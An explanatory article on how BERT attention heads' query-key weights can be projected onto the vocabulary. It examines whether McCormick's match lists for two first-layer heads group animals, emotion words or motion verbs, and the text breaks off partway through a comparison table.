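# Word-category tests of BERT attention heads: do vocabulary projections group animals, emotions or motion verbs?

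## How a BERT attention head works and how the vocabulary is projected through it

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Transformers process text with units called attention heads. For each word in a passage, a head determines which other words the model takes information from and what information it copies. Given "dog", a head might give high scores to other animals, such as "cat" and "wolf", to words that often appear beside "dog", such as "guard" and "hot", or to words with nothing recognisable in common.

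The weights of a BERT attention head, which are the numbers set by training, can give some indication of which words it groups together, even without running any text through the model. The method is to multiply the head's weights with the word vectors that BERT stores and list the words that match best. *Inspecting Head Behavior through Pattern Projections*, by the tutorial writer Chris McCormick (February 2025), gives such lists for animals, emotion words, motion verbs and abstract nouns. Interpreting them takes some knowledge of what BERT stores and how a head computes its scores.

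### Tokens, layers and training

BERT breaks text into tokens, which are items of a fixed vocabulary. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced the model in *BERT* and reported a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. The exact default in Hugging Face's software library, which McCormick used, is 30,522. Most tokens are whole words or pieces of words. A common word such as "dog" has its own token, while a rarer word splits into several, with ## marking each piece that continues a word. A few tokens are special symbols: [CLS] opens every input, [SEP] marks a boundary between two stretches of text, and [MASK] stands in for a hidden word.

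BERT stores an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers, for each token. The embedding of "dog" is the same in every sentence. BERT adds a vector for the token's position and another for the stretch of text it belongs to at the input, and the layers then revise the result using the surrounding words. McCormick examined BERT-base, the smaller of the two models that Devlin and colleagues describe. It has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 heads in total. Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so "layer 0, head 3" means the fourth head of the first layer.

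Devlin and colleagues trained BERT mainly to fill in blanks in 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens at random for BERT to predict, replacing 80% of those with [MASK] and 10% with random tokens, and leaving the other 10% unchanged. They also trained it to predict whether one passage really followed another. Each token in BERT can attend to tokens on both sides of it, whereas the GPT models of the time let a token attend only to its left. In "The guard dog barked", BERT can therefore use both "guard" and "barked" to represent "dog".

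This training rewards a head for whatever helps recover the missing token, not for sorting words by kind in itself. More than one relation between words can help. For example, "dog" is a better guess for a blank when "guard" is next to it or when the sentence mentions cats. The training objective alone gives no strong reason to expect either animals or words that often appear near "dog" at the top of a head's scores for "dog".

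### From two sets of weights to one matrix

Each head has four weight matrices: query, key, value and output. The first three each reduce a vector of 768 numbers to one of 64, and the output matrix expands 64 numbers back to 768. The head size follows a rule from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer. The model's width is divided by the number of heads, here 768 by 12, so the heads together take about as much computation as one full-width head.

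Only the query and key weights bear on which tokens a head attends to. Let x_i be the vector of the token doing the attending, say "dog", and x_j the vector of a token it might attend to, say "guard". The head multiplies x_i by the query weights W_Q and x_j by the key weights W_K, and takes the dot product of the two results:

score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j)

The dot product of two column vectors a and b is aᵀb, where the raised T turns a column into a row. Transposing a product also reverses its order, so (W_Q x_i)ᵀ equals x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ. The score becomes

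score(i, j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j

The two matrices in the middle do not depend on the words. Their product, W_Qᵀ W_K, is a single matrix of 768 rows and 768 columns, the query-key matrix. Now group the terms differently:

score(i, j) = (x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K) · x_j

The bracket holds 768 numbers, as many as an embedding, and the score is its dot product with x_j. McCormick, in *Patterns and Messages* (2025), a series of posts from the same month, calls this kind of vector a "pattern", meaning a template that other vectors match more or less well. The pattern vector of "dog" represents the kind of vector to which the head gives a high score when x_i is "dog". This regrouping makes the method possible because a query has only 64 numbers and can't be compared directly with a word's embedding, whereas a pattern vector has 768. The head's own arithmetic amounts to comparing pattern vectors with token vectors.

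To turn scores into attention, the head divides them by 8, the square root of 64, and applies the softmax function, which converts all the scores for one attending token into positive weights that sum to one. These weights depend only on the differences among those scores. We can therefore compare the scores that "dog" gives to "guard" and "cat", but not a raw score for "dog" with a raw score for "couch". Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out this difficulty in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* and see no clearly right way to normalise it away.

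For example, suppose that embeddings have three numbers and the head has size one, with query weights (1, 0, 2) and key weights (0, 3, 1). Let "dog" be (1, 1, 0) and "guard" be (0, 1, 1). The query for "dog" is 1 and the key for "guard" is 4, so the score is their product, 4. The score can also be computed with the query-key matrix, whose rows are (0, 3, 1), (0, 0, 0) and (0, 6, 2). Multiplying "dog" by this matrix gives the pattern vector (0, 3, 1), whose dot product with "guard" is again 4.

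Every row of that small matrix is a multiple of (0, 3, 1), so the matrix has rank one. The pattern vector it produces for any input word is also a multiple of (0, 3, 1). The head therefore ranks the vocabulary in the same order for every word, except that the order is reversed when the multiple is negative and there is no ranking when it is zero.

A real BERT head has 64 such directions instead of one. Each of its pattern vectors is a sum of the 64 rows of W_K, weighted by the 64 numbers in the query. The query-key matrix therefore has rank at most 64. Its 589,824 entries depend on only 98,304 weights, and the pattern vectors of all 30,522 tokens lie in a 64-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space.

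The low rank restricts what a head can do. *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) describes some earlier forms of attention that used one full-rank matrix. It gives plain similarity, the dot product of the two vectors themselves, as an example of what the low-rank version cannot express. A head that scored every token by its overall similarity to the input word would probably rank "dog" itself and other animals near the top for "dog", provided that BERT's embeddings place animals close together. But a BERT head can measure similarity only along its own 64 directions. These might separate animals from everything else, or they might relate to grammar or to which words follow "hot", as in "hot dog".

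Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, prove that a head with fewer dimensions than the input has tokens cannot produce every possible distribution of attention over that input. The practical effect looks modest. When they trained the larger BERT with 32 narrower heads instead of 8, keeping the total number of weights the same, its F1 score on a question-answering benchmark fell from 90.89 to 90.45.

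The low rank also affects how high a match can score. A random vector in the full space has, on average, one-twelfth of its squared length inside any given 64-dimensional slice. Its cosine similarity with a pattern vector, a measure of how closely the two directions agree, can therefore hardly exceed 0.29, the square root of one-twelfth. Trained embeddings are not random directions, and some of McCormick's matches score higher. Still, a similarity of 0.2, which would be low between two ordinary word vectors, can be a top match here.

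### Projecting the vocabulary through a head

With the query-key matrix in hand, the procedure is short.

1. Take the embedding of one input word from BERT's stored table. If the word splits into several tokens, McCormick's code uses the first and prints a warning. He kept "joyful", "ecstatic", "elated" and "cheery" out of his word groups for this reason.
2. Multiply the embedding by the head's query-key matrix. The result is the pattern vector.
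3. Compute the cosine similarity between the pattern vector and each of the 30,522 embeddings.
4. Sort the tokens by similarity and keep the top fifteen.

These fifteen tokens are the word's match list for that head. For "dog" at layer 0, head 2, the list starts with "hot", "sent", "watch" and "guard".

Vocabulary projection means comparing a vector or matrix from inside a model with every token embedding and listing the best matches. Step 3 differs slightly from what the head computes because it uses cosine similarity, which compares only directions, while the head's dot product also favours tokens with long embeddings. McCormick wrote functions for both and chose cosine because it seemed to work.

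The procedure uses no sentence and no forward pass (a run of text through the model's layers). It always returns the same list for the same weights and word. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) explains the appeal of this approach. Running a model over many texts takes a lot of compute, and findings about a head from those texts may not hold for others. A projection covers the whole vocabulary at once, including words that would seldom appear in a sample of sentences.

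The method uses a token's embedding in place of the vector the head would really receive. This substitution is reasonable in layer 0, because no earlier layer has mixed in any context. There, the head receives the token's own embedding plus position and passage information, after a rescaling step. The method leaves out those additions and the head's bias terms. The substitution gets worse in higher layers, where the vector at the position of "dog" also contains information from neighbouring tokens. McCormick limits his own claim to "at least the first few layers of BERT".

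The embedding of "dog" enters on the query side, so its match list holds tokens that "dog" would attend to. Finding the tokens that would attend to "dog" requires multiplying from the other side, as W_Qᵀ W_K x_dog, and the result can be quite different because the query-key matrix need not be symmetric. McCormick's use of the word "pattern" makes this easy to miss. In the explanation of attention in *Patterns and Messages*, each context token supplies a pattern, and the attending token is matched against it. In the BERT code, the pattern comes from the attending token. The lists for "dog", "happy" and the other words all follow the code, so they show which tokens each word would attend to.

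If the fifteen tokens for "dog" have nothing visible in common, the head may still do something with "dog". Vocabulary projection can only reveal behaviour that corresponds to word identity or meaning, and a head may respond to position or to some signal that no token embedding resembles. When McCormick applied the method to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that predicts text from left to right, few of the pattern vectors for his test sentence were readable. In one late head, the pattern for "baseball" looked like noise, but McCormick judged the attention it drew from the other tokens to be meaningful.

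### The value-output half of the head

A head's other two matrices determine what it does with the tokens it attends to. The value weights W_V turn each attended token's vector into 64 numbers. The head averages these using the attention weights, and the output weights W_O expand the average back to 768 numbers, which the layer adds to the attending token's vector. Most presentations show the output weights for all of a layer's heads as one large matrix, but each head uses only its own slice, as McCormick shows in the first post of his series. The slice is therefore as much a part of the head as its query weights are.

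The value and output weights combine in the same way as the query and key weights. Their product W_O W_V, the value-output matrix, is also 768 by 768 with rank at most 64. If the attention weight from "dog" to "guard" is 0.6, the head adds 0.6 × W_O W_V x_guard to the vector for "dog". It would add the same thing to the vector for "couch" if the attention weight from "couch" to "guard" were also 0.6. Elhage and colleagues emphasize this separation between which tokens a head moves information from and what information it moves.

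McCormick's BERT lists come from the query-key matrix alone. They can suggest that "dog" attends to "guard" at some head, but not what "dog" receives as a result. They could therefore miss a head that treats animals alike. Its match lists for "dog", "cat" and "wolf" could share no words, even though it writes nearly the same vector whenever any token attends to an animal.

### Where the method comes from

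McCormick worked out the merged matrices himself, then discovered that researchers already used them. He credits a 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, who studied attention-only transformers with at most two layers, leaving out biases and normalisation. They multiplied a first-layer query-key matrix by the token embeddings on both sides to get a table with a score for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. With some 50,000 tokens, such a table has about 2.5 billion entries, and they searched it for the largest entries.

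Dar and colleagues extended the idea to all the weight matrices of full-sized models, including those outside the attention heads, and worked mostly with a GPT-2 model of 384 heads. For each head, they read the highest-scoring pairs of tokens. McCormick's match list for "dog" amounts to a single row from a table of such scores, with each entry adjusted for the length of the embedding. The top pairs of the whole table show what a head responds to most strongly, but a row has a top fifteen even for a word to which the head hardly responds.

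Besides giving examples, Dar and colleagues tested whether projected weights relate to what a model computes. They ran 60 film reviews through GPT-2 and took the most active weight vectors at each layer. The top tokens of those vectors overlapped more with the top tokens of the layer's actual output than with those of a randomly chosen output. This is decent support for vocabulary projection in general, but the test covered the value and output weights and the feed-forward layers (the other main component of a transformer), not the query-key matrix. The evidence that query-key matrices in GPT-2 are readable comes from hand-picked heads.

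In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) label each head of a small GPT-2 with the tokens whose vectors lie most fully within that head's 64-dimensional subspace.

Dar and colleagues acknowledge that BERT fits their framework less well than GPT-2 does. GPT-2 makes its prediction by multiplying its last vector directly with the token embeddings, which is a reason to think its internal vectors can also be compared with embeddings. BERT first passes its last vector through a small non-linear network, while the framework strictly requires a linear step. Dar and colleagues doubted that this would be a serious obstacle in practice. They compared BERT-base models trained from different random starting points and found that, after projection onto the vocabulary, a layer's weights in one model tended to correlate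 best with those of the same layer in the other. Without projection, the matching looked random. Projected BERT weights therefore carry something that separately trained models share, but the comparison doesn't show whether a person can identify it from fifteen tokens at a time.

The caveat matters less for a first-layer query-key matrix. The queries and keys of layer 0 act almost directly on the input embeddings, and the non-linear network comes at the end of the model, so comparing a pattern vector with those embeddings requires no assumption about how BERT makes its predictions. The caveat matters more for the value-output matrix, because its products contribute to a vector that must pass through every remaining layer and the non-linear network before BERT compares it with its vocabulary.

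## What it would mean for a head to specialise on a word category

McCormick fed several groups of words to layer 0, head 2, and explained the purpose of each group in a code comment. He used furniture words to check whether the head maps "couch" to physical items, animals to check whether the behaviour he had noticed for "dog" carries over to them, and abstract nouns to check whether the head "groups" abstract concepts. These comments describe different results. Suppose a head's highest-scoring words for every animal are "guard" and "hot". The behaviour for "dog" then carries over to "cat", but no animal appears among the top words for either. Whether this head groups animals depends on whether grouping means giving animals similar results or matching them with other animals.

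### Four claims

Let C be a category such as animals, let a and b be two different members of C, and let c be a token outside it. The query-key matrix is M, and the pattern vector of a is p_a = x_aᵀ M. The inequalities below should hold for typical choices of a, b and c, but not necessarily for every choice.

A head has a *shared pattern* for C if the members produce similar pattern vectors:

cos(p_a, p_b) > cos(p_a, p_c)

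A head that specialises on animal words gives its high scores to much the same tokens whether the attending word is "dog" or "cat", and those tokens can be of any kind.

A head shows *same-category match* if a member's match list contains other members:

cos(p_a, x_b) > cos(p_a, x_c)

Here "dog" attends to "cat" and "wolf".

A head has a *preference* for C if it attends to members whatever the input word. For nearly every token w in the vocabulary,

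x_wᵀ M x_b > x_wᵀ M x_c

Both sides have the same attending word, so comparing raw scores is safe here.

*Category output* concerns the value-output matrix. The head writes members of C into the result if, for the tokens w that it attends to,

(W_O W_V x_w) · x_b > (W_O W_V x_w) · x_c

*Traveling Words* (2023) gives an example of a head whose value-output directions mostly relate to jobs and industries.

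The word-group test gives evidence only on shared patterns and same-category match. The evidence on same-category match is direct, because one can look for other members of the category in a word's match list. The evidence on shared patterns is less direct, because McCormick printed match lists and not the cosines between pattern vectors. Nearly identical pattern vectors will have nearly identical lists, but vectors that are only fairly similar may have few listed tokens in common.

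A claim that a head prefers a category covers every input word in the vocabulary, but McCormick tried only 22 words on one head and 25 on the other. If animals also appeared in the results for "table" and "justice", that would only hint at a preference. The missing bias terms also matter for preference, because one of them shifts a token's score by the same amount for every attending word. The test can't show whether a head outputs a category, because it doesn't use W_O or W_V.

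Preference can also be mistaken for same-category match. A head that attends to animals whatever the input will list animals for "dog", just as a head that matches categories would. The only way to tell the two apart is to feed in words from outside the category and check whether the head still lists animals.

### An example in two dimensions

Let "dog" be (1, 0), "cat" be (0.9, 0.1) and "guard" be (0.1, 1). The two animals are close together, and "guard" is far from both. Consider three possible query-key matrices.

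The identity matrix leaves every vector as it is, so the pattern vector of "dog" is just (1, 0).

The matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) moves the first coordinate into second place and discards the original second coordinate. It turns "dog" into (0, 1) and "cat" into (0, 0.9), which both point in almost exactly the same direction as "guard".

The matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0) rotates each word's vector by a quarter turn. It maps "dog" to (0, 1), "cat" to (−0.1, 0.9) and "guard" to (−1, 0.1).

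| Query-key matrix | "dog" pattern with "cat" embedding | "dog" pattern with "guard" embedding | "dog" and "cat" patterns | "dog" and "guard" patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.994 | 0.100 | 0.994 | 0.100 |
| Rows (0, 1), (0, 0) | 0.110 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Quarter turn | 0.110 | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.100 |

Under the identity matrix, "dog" matches "cat" but not "guard", so the animals show same-category match, and they also share a pattern. Under the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), both animals match "guard" but not each other, since the pattern of "cat" has a cosine of exactly 0 with "dog". The animals still share a pattern but fail same-category match completely.

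Under that matrix, however, "guard" itself gets the pattern (0, 0.1), which points the same way as the animals' patterns. This happens with any rank-one matrix, and it isn't specialisation. Under the quarter turn, "dog" and "cat" share a pattern that "guard" lacks, and that pattern still points at "guard". A head can therefore treat animals distinctively even when its match lists contain no animals.

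### Category members and collocates

Linguists call the relation between two words *paradigmatic* if one can replace the other, as "cat" can replace "dog", and *syntagmatic* if they occur together, as collocates such as "guard" and "dog" do. *Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology Analysis* (2017) bases the paradigmatic relation on substitution and points out that one has to measure it indirectly, through the other words that the two occur with. *The Corpus Replication Task* (2018) gives "apple" and "pear" as an example of substitutes and "hermetically sealed" as an example of words that occur together. The relation between members of a category is mostly paradigmatic.

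The same training can produce both relations. GloVe, a method for learning word vectors from counts of which words occur together, learns two vectors for each word, one for the word itself and one for its role as context for other words. Users normally add the two, but *Parallax* (2019) kept them separate. The neighbours of "king" included "emperor", "prince" and "pope" with the word vectors, and "kingdom", "england" and "scotland" with the context vectors. An attention head's query and key weights can likewise map the same word to two different vectors, so nothing in the architecture favours one relation over the other.

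Some cases are hard to classify because a word can be both a member of the same category and a collocate. "Cat" is both for "dog", since "cats and dogs" is a common phrase. *Similarity between Words Computed by Spreading Activation on an English Dictionary* notes more generally that a paradigmatic relation can hold within a sentence as well as across sentences. Finding "cat" in the list for "dog" is therefore weak evidence of a same-category match. An animal word that rarely appears in a sentence with "dog", such as "whale", would be better evidence.

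"Sea lion" poses a different problem. If "sea" appears in the list for "lion", it is a collocate, since the sea is not an animal. But "sea lion" names an animal, so a reader hoping to find animals may be tempted to count "sea" as an animal word.

"Fly" can mean an insect or a verb, and BERT stores a single embedding for both. McCormick grouped it with "run", "walk" and "drive". If its match list contained a bird, we couldn't tell from the list alone whether the head had matched two animals or had matched a verb with a word that often appears near it, since birds fly.

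McCormick's emotion words include "content", along with "happy" and "cheerful". In books and encyclopedia articles, "content" is probably more often a noun, as in "the content of the article". If the head's list for "content" looks nothing like its list for "happy", the cause may be the embedding rather than the head. The model McCormick used also ignores capital letters, so "wolf" shares its embedding with the surname Wolf.

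The test can still be useful despite these problems, but one should decide which words count as members before reading the lists and give more weight to words with one main sense.

### Why expect heads to specialise on categories at all?

The case for specialisation rests on roughly three premises. BERT's embeddings already place similar words close together. A head reads only a 64-dimensional part of each embedding, so it could pick out the part that animal words share. Training favours heads that do different things, so some head should end up specialising in animals.

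The safest premise is that words of one kind have similar embeddings. *Mixing syntagmatic and paradigmatic information for concept detection* (2019) says that word embeddings in general tend to capture paradigmatic relations. *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure* (2023) found that, in a BERT model trained on Wikipedia, the embeddings of two words from the same topic had higher cosine similarity than those of words from different topics. But a topic, unlike a category, is a set of words that appear in the same documents, so "dog" may share a topic with "leash" and "vet". The words closest to "dog" in BERT's embeddings therefore probably include both other animals and words that often appear near "dog".

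The premise also proves less than it seems to. The difference between two pattern vectors is

p_a − p_b = (x_a − x_b)ᵀ M

If "dog" and "cat" have similar embeddings, their pattern vectors will tend to be similar too, unless M discards what the two words have in common. Similar patterns can therefore come from the embeddings without the head being specialised, so the embeddings have to serve as a baseline.

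A head's 64 dimensions seem to be enough to represent a word category. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, studied heads in two much later models, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. Their prompts listed items from several categories and then named one category. They picked the heads that attended most selectively to items in the named category, and compared how queries and keys varied together when the key belonged to that category and when it did not. For fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries, the difference was a single direction per category. When they swapped the components of keys along these five directions, attention moved from one category to another, though not completely. The query came from the end of a prompt that had asked for a category, which differs from "dog" attending to "cat" unprompted,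 but the result shows that a category can fit into very few dimensions.

A head with room for a category won't necessarily represent it. *Symmetry Breaking Is the Price of Finite Capacity* (2026) treats a head as a similarity measure of limited rank and shows that the best such head keeps the strongest directions of the similarity it has to learn. In BERT's first layer, those directions might well concern grammar or word frequency. The paper also shows that when several directions are equally strong and the rank is too low to keep them all, the head keeps only some. By analogy, a head could group "dog" with "wolf" but leave out "lion".

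The premise that heads divide the labour has mixed support. Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020), in *A Primer in BERTology*, surveyed over 150 studies of BERT and concluded that some heads seem to specialise, for example in attending to the objects of verbs. *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (2025) found that heads differ in how much they emphasise repeated tokens, although nearly all heads in the last layers have similar attention maps. These divisions are by grammatical role or repetition, not by word category. Rogers and colleagues also report that fewer than half of the heads in fine-tuned BERT models showed an attention pattern that might carry linguistic information, and that much of the rest attended to special tokens and punctuation. Training also rewards only the combined output of all the heads, so it does not require any single head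 to have a clearly defined function.

The most serious objection is that a head helps by bringing in useful context, and another animal is seldom the most useful context for "dog". The embedding of "dog" already encodes that a dog is an animal, so "cat" mostly repeats this information. "Hot", however, can change the word's meaning completely, and "guard" narrows down which sort of dog the text is about.

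BERT's training makes this objection stronger. When BERT has to fill in a hidden "dog", the position usually holds the embedding of [MASK], so the pattern vector of "dog" isn't used. That vector matters mainly where "dog" is already visible. There, the head helps by making "dog" more informative for predicting other words, and finding more animal words isn't an obvious way to do that.

Attention to another word in the same category can still be useful, since a second animal may indicate that the text is about pets or is a fable. *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure* offers some theoretical support. It shows that, for a one-layer model trained to fill in hidden words, the best attention weights favour the same word and other words from its topic over words from different topics. But the proof assumes text generated from a topic model, which draws words from a topic without regard to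 order. In such text "cat" and "leash" are equivalent partners for "dog", so the theorem gives no reason to expect more attention to category members than to collocates. It also constrains only a weighted average of attention to the same word and attention to other words from its topic.

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the two relations. It derives approximate formulas for a transformer's weights early in training. One part of the formulas measures whether two words tend to follow the same words, as "car" and "truck" do. Another measures which words appear earlier in a word's context, and could link an animal to its habitat. The query-key weights combine both. The analysis concerns models that predict the next word, with one large query-key matrix per layer instead of several small heads, so it applies to BERT only loosely.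 Still, it suggests that we can reasonably expect a mixture of category members and collocates.

### What same-category match requires of the matrix

Any query-key matrix splits into a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part T:

M = S + T, where S = (M + Mᵀ)/2 and T = (M − Mᵀ)/2

The symmetric part gives the same score to "dog" attending to "cat" as to "cat" attending to "dog". The antisymmetric part gives the two directions opposite scores, so any word scores zero with itself.

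Let m be the average embedding of the words in a category. If one averages the score x_aᵀ M x_b over all ordered pairs of members, counting each word with itself, the result is mᵀ M m. The antisymmetric part contributes nothing to this, since mᵀ T m = 0. Therefore

average score within the category = mᵀ S m

For members to attend to one another on average, this number has to be higher than the average score that members give to other tokens. If the embeddings average out to roughly zero over the rest of the vocabulary, this means mᵀ S m must be positive, so same-category match needs a symmetric part that is positive along the direction the category's members share.

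In the two-dimensional example, the average of "dog" and "cat" is (0.95, 0.05). The within-category score is 0.905 for the identity matrix, about 0.05 for the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and exactly 0 for the quarter turn, which has no symmetric part. Symmetry alone doesn't guarantee a positive score. The negative of the identity matrix is symmetric but gives −0.905, which means it disfavours pairing animal words with one another.

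Matching a category requires less of a head than matching identical words. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) argues that, to detect identical tokens, a head needs them to overlap with most or all of the directions in its query-key matrix. Detecting a category may require overlap with just one direction, as in the heads that Lee and colleagues examined.

O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, proved that the symmetric part S of a head has equally many positive and negative eigenvalues, provided that the query and key weights together are not redundant. Each eigenvalue gives the sign and strength with which S scores a vector against itself along a particular direction. With BERT's dimensions, similarity between words raises the score along 64 directions and lowers it along another 64, while S has no effect on the remaining 640. Real heads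 therefore differ from a pure similarity measure such as the identity matrix, whose eigenvalues are all positive.

The numbers of positive and negative directions are equal, but their strengths can differ. O'Desky examined 9,512 heads in fourteen models, none of them BERT, and classed 57% as leaning positive and 14% as leaning negative. In the small GPT-2, whose heads have the same dimensions as those of BERT-base, the split was much closer, at 37% and 29%. A positive lean makes attraction between similar words more likely in general, but it doesn't show whether the direction for animals is one of the positive ones.

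*The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect BERT's query-key matrices to be fairly symmetric. It shows that each pair of words in a training text adds a term to the matrix, depending on how one word helps to predict the other. In GPT-2 only the earlier word can help predict the later one, whereas in BERT each can help predict the other. If the two words are about equally helpful, their combined contribution is nearly symmetric. The argument applies best when both words are hidden in the same pass. By the paper's formula, at BERT's masking rate there are only about 18 such pairs for every 100 with only one word hidden.

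Saponati and colleagues then measured symmetry in trained models, using a score that runs from −1 for a fully antisymmetric matrix to 1 for a fully symmetric one. The median across layers was 0.51 for BERT-base and 0.15 for GPT-2. On this scale, 0.51 means that the symmetric part accounts for about three-quarters of the matrix's squared size. The printed formula contains an extra factor of 2 that doesn't fit the scale, and if the reported scores include it, the share is closer to 63%. BERT is more symmetric than GPT-2 in either case.

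This symmetry makes same-category matching somewhat likelier, because a strongly antisymmetric matrix would leave little room for it. But the symmetry score ignores sign, so a matrix that reduces attention between similar words can score just as high. More importantly, collocates such as "guard" and "dog" help to predict each other. The matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) is fully symmetric, and under it "dog" and "guard" match each other, but "dog" does not match "cat". One would therefore expect symmetry from a model that has learned collocates just as much as from one that has learned categories.

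The measurements also cover whole layers, not single heads. If one head makes "dog" attend to "guard" and another makes "guard" attend to "dog", neither head's matrix is symmetric, but their sum is. In the models that Saponati and colleagues trained to fill in hidden words, the early layers were less symmetric than the late ones, whereas McCormick's word groups went to two heads in the first layer.

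One of their experiments gives slightly more direct support. They started some models with key weights equal to the query weights, so every head initially measured only similarity. On Wikipedia text, a 12-layer model started this way reached the ordinary model's final loss 20% sooner, but there was no gain on a smaller set of online comments. Attending to similar words is evidently a decent starting point for this kind of training, though the models became less symmetric as they learned.

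## The word-group test on two first-layer heads and its results

In his post of 20 February 2025, McCormick ran four words through every head in BERT's first four layers, skimmed the match lists for interesting examples, and then tried larger groups of words on two of the heads. He did not start from a hypothesis about word categories, though his introduction mentions one expectation, that early-layer patterns tend to be more about syntax.

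### The scan of 48 heads

A GPT model suggested the four words "couch", "dog", "run" and "happy". Across 48 heads, they produced 192 match lists containing 2,880 entries in total. The post shows only a small part of these entries.

Many of the pattern vectors resembled special tokens more than any word. For "couch" at layer 1, head 1, the best match was [CLS], with a cosine similarity of 0.55, followed by [MASK] at 0.29 and [SEP] at 0.23. The rest of the list was mostly word pieces such as "##rricular" and "##fully". The post's summary table shows ten of the 192 lists, and a special token ranks first in six of them. McCormick connects this with *What Does BERT Look at?*, which found heads that attend to delimiter tokens when BERT processes text. A list led by [CLS] doesn't help identify a word category, because the head may respond to almost any word in the same way.

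At layer 2, head 6, the best match for "couch" was "couch" itself, at 0.23, followed by "sofa", at 0.20. McCormick took this to mean that the head attends to the input token. "Sofa" belongs to the same category as "couch" but is also a near-synonym, and the next two entries were "lagoon" and the word piece "##ppel", both at 0.17. There is no sign that this head would match "couch" with a different kind of furniture, such as "table".

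The lists for "run" are easier to interpret. At layer 0, head 1, they include "election", "mayor", "innings", "wickets", "theatre" and "sales", which relate to different senses of "run". At layer 1, head 3, almost every entry comes from sport, including "pitcher", "goalkeeper", "bowler" and "shortstop". Neither list contains another motion verb. McCormick called these "disambiguating heads" because the matching words would determine which sense of "run" applies.

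The sports list looks like a category, but it groups contexts for "run" rather than motion verbs. The head might also produce sports words for unrelated inputs. Its lists for "couch" and "happy" would help to rule that out, but the post doesn't show them.

### The two heads and their word groups

McCormick then fed 22 words to layer 0, head 3, and 25 words to layer 0, head 2. The code comments give a purpose for each group at head 2, but not for those at head 3.

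| Head | Words | Purpose in the code comment |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, head 3 | happy, content, cheerful, sad, miserable, depressed | None |
| Layer 0, head 3 | scared, confused, hopeful, discouraged | None |
| Layer 0, head 3 | cat, wolf, puppy | None |
| Layer 0, head 3 | walk, walking, walked | None |
| Layer 0, head 3 | jump, jumping, jumped | None |
| Layer 0, head 3 | justice, freedom, democracy | None |
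| Layer 0, head 2 | couch, chair, table, bed, sofa | Does "couch" map to physical items? |
| Layer 0, head 2 | dog, cat, lion, elephant, wolf | Does the behaviour for "dog" generalise? |
| Layer 0, head 2 | run, sprint, walk, fly, drive | Does "run" find action-based contexts? |
| Layer 0, head 2 | guard, watch, alert, detect, surveillance | Follow up "guard", "watch" and "radio" from the list for "dog" |
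| Layer 0, head 2 | freedom, justice, law, rights, democracy | Does the head group abstract concepts? |

He avoided words that split into several tokens, which limits the test to fairly common words.

In *Reframing Attention*, a post from two days earlier, McCormick (2025) had already reported Head 3's first five matches for "happy": "make", "making", "made", "makes" and "people". He described the head as "searching for" these words. He therefore began the follow-up with a head he had picked for its striking matches, and the emotion words extended the original input, "happy".

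The printed results for the word groups leave out the similarity scores, so a reader can see which tokens ranked highest but not how closely they matched.

### Layer 0, head 3: emotion words and animals

None of the 150 entries in this head's lists for the ten emotion words names an emotion, so the head shows no same-category match for emotions. The closest entries are "felt", in the list for "happy", and "trust", in the list for "confused".

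Half of the lists contain forms of the verb "make". "Happy", "content", "sad" and "miserable" each have "make", "making", "made", "makes" and the word piece "##made" among their fifteen matches, and "depressed" has all of these except "makes". The verb appears with both pleasant and unpleasant emotions. "Content" shares seven entries with "happy", even though it is often a noun.

Grammar could plausibly explain half of the group, though McCormick doesn't propose this. English uses "make" with an object and an adjective, as in "the news made him happy", so a head that links adjectives to the verbs governing them would produce lists like these. But the lists for "cheerful", "scared", "confused", "hopeful" and "discouraged" contain no form of "make", even though "it made her hopeful" is also good English.

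Seven entries in the list for "confused" express negation or absence: "nobody", "never", "not", "nothing", "without", "absence" and "lacking". The common phrase "not to be confused with" might explain "not", but it is unlikely to explain "absence".

The lists for "cat", "wolf" and "puppy" contain no animals among their 45 entries. [MASK] comes first in all three, as it does for eight of the other words tried on this head. The list for "cat" includes "fifty", "twenty", "forty" and "50", while the list for "puppy" has different numbers, such as 266 and 338. The list for "wolf" includes "melody", "dementia", "lullaby" and several characters from non-Latin scripts. "Puppy" shares three entries with "cat" ([MASK], [CLS] and "una") but six with "scared".

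### Layer 0, head 3: "walk", "jump" and the abstract nouns

The most regular result in the test comes from "walk" and "jump". The list for "walk" is "help", "helping", "let", "saw", "watching", "helped", "helps", "watched", "make", "letting", "watch", "made", "seen", "making" and "on". All but "on" are forms of "help", "let", "see", "watch" or "make". Thirteen of the fifteen words for "jump" are also forms of these verbs, and the exceptions are "from" and "force".

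These five verbs can all take an object followed by a bare verb, without "to", as in "make him jump" or "let her walk". Wordsmyth's dictionary page *Grammatical pattern* lists only twelve such English verbs, including all five. The three exceptions also relate to the input, since people "walk on" things, "jump from" things, and "force" someone to jump. Head 3 therefore seems to link a bare verb to the verb that governs it. This, too, is an inference from the lists and not McCormick's own reading.

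The different forms of the two verbs allow a further check. If the head groups words by the action they name, the list for "walk" should resemble the list for "walked". If grammar matters more, it should resemble the list for "jump". The table gives the number of entries each pair of lists shares.

| | walking | walked | jump | jumping | jumped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
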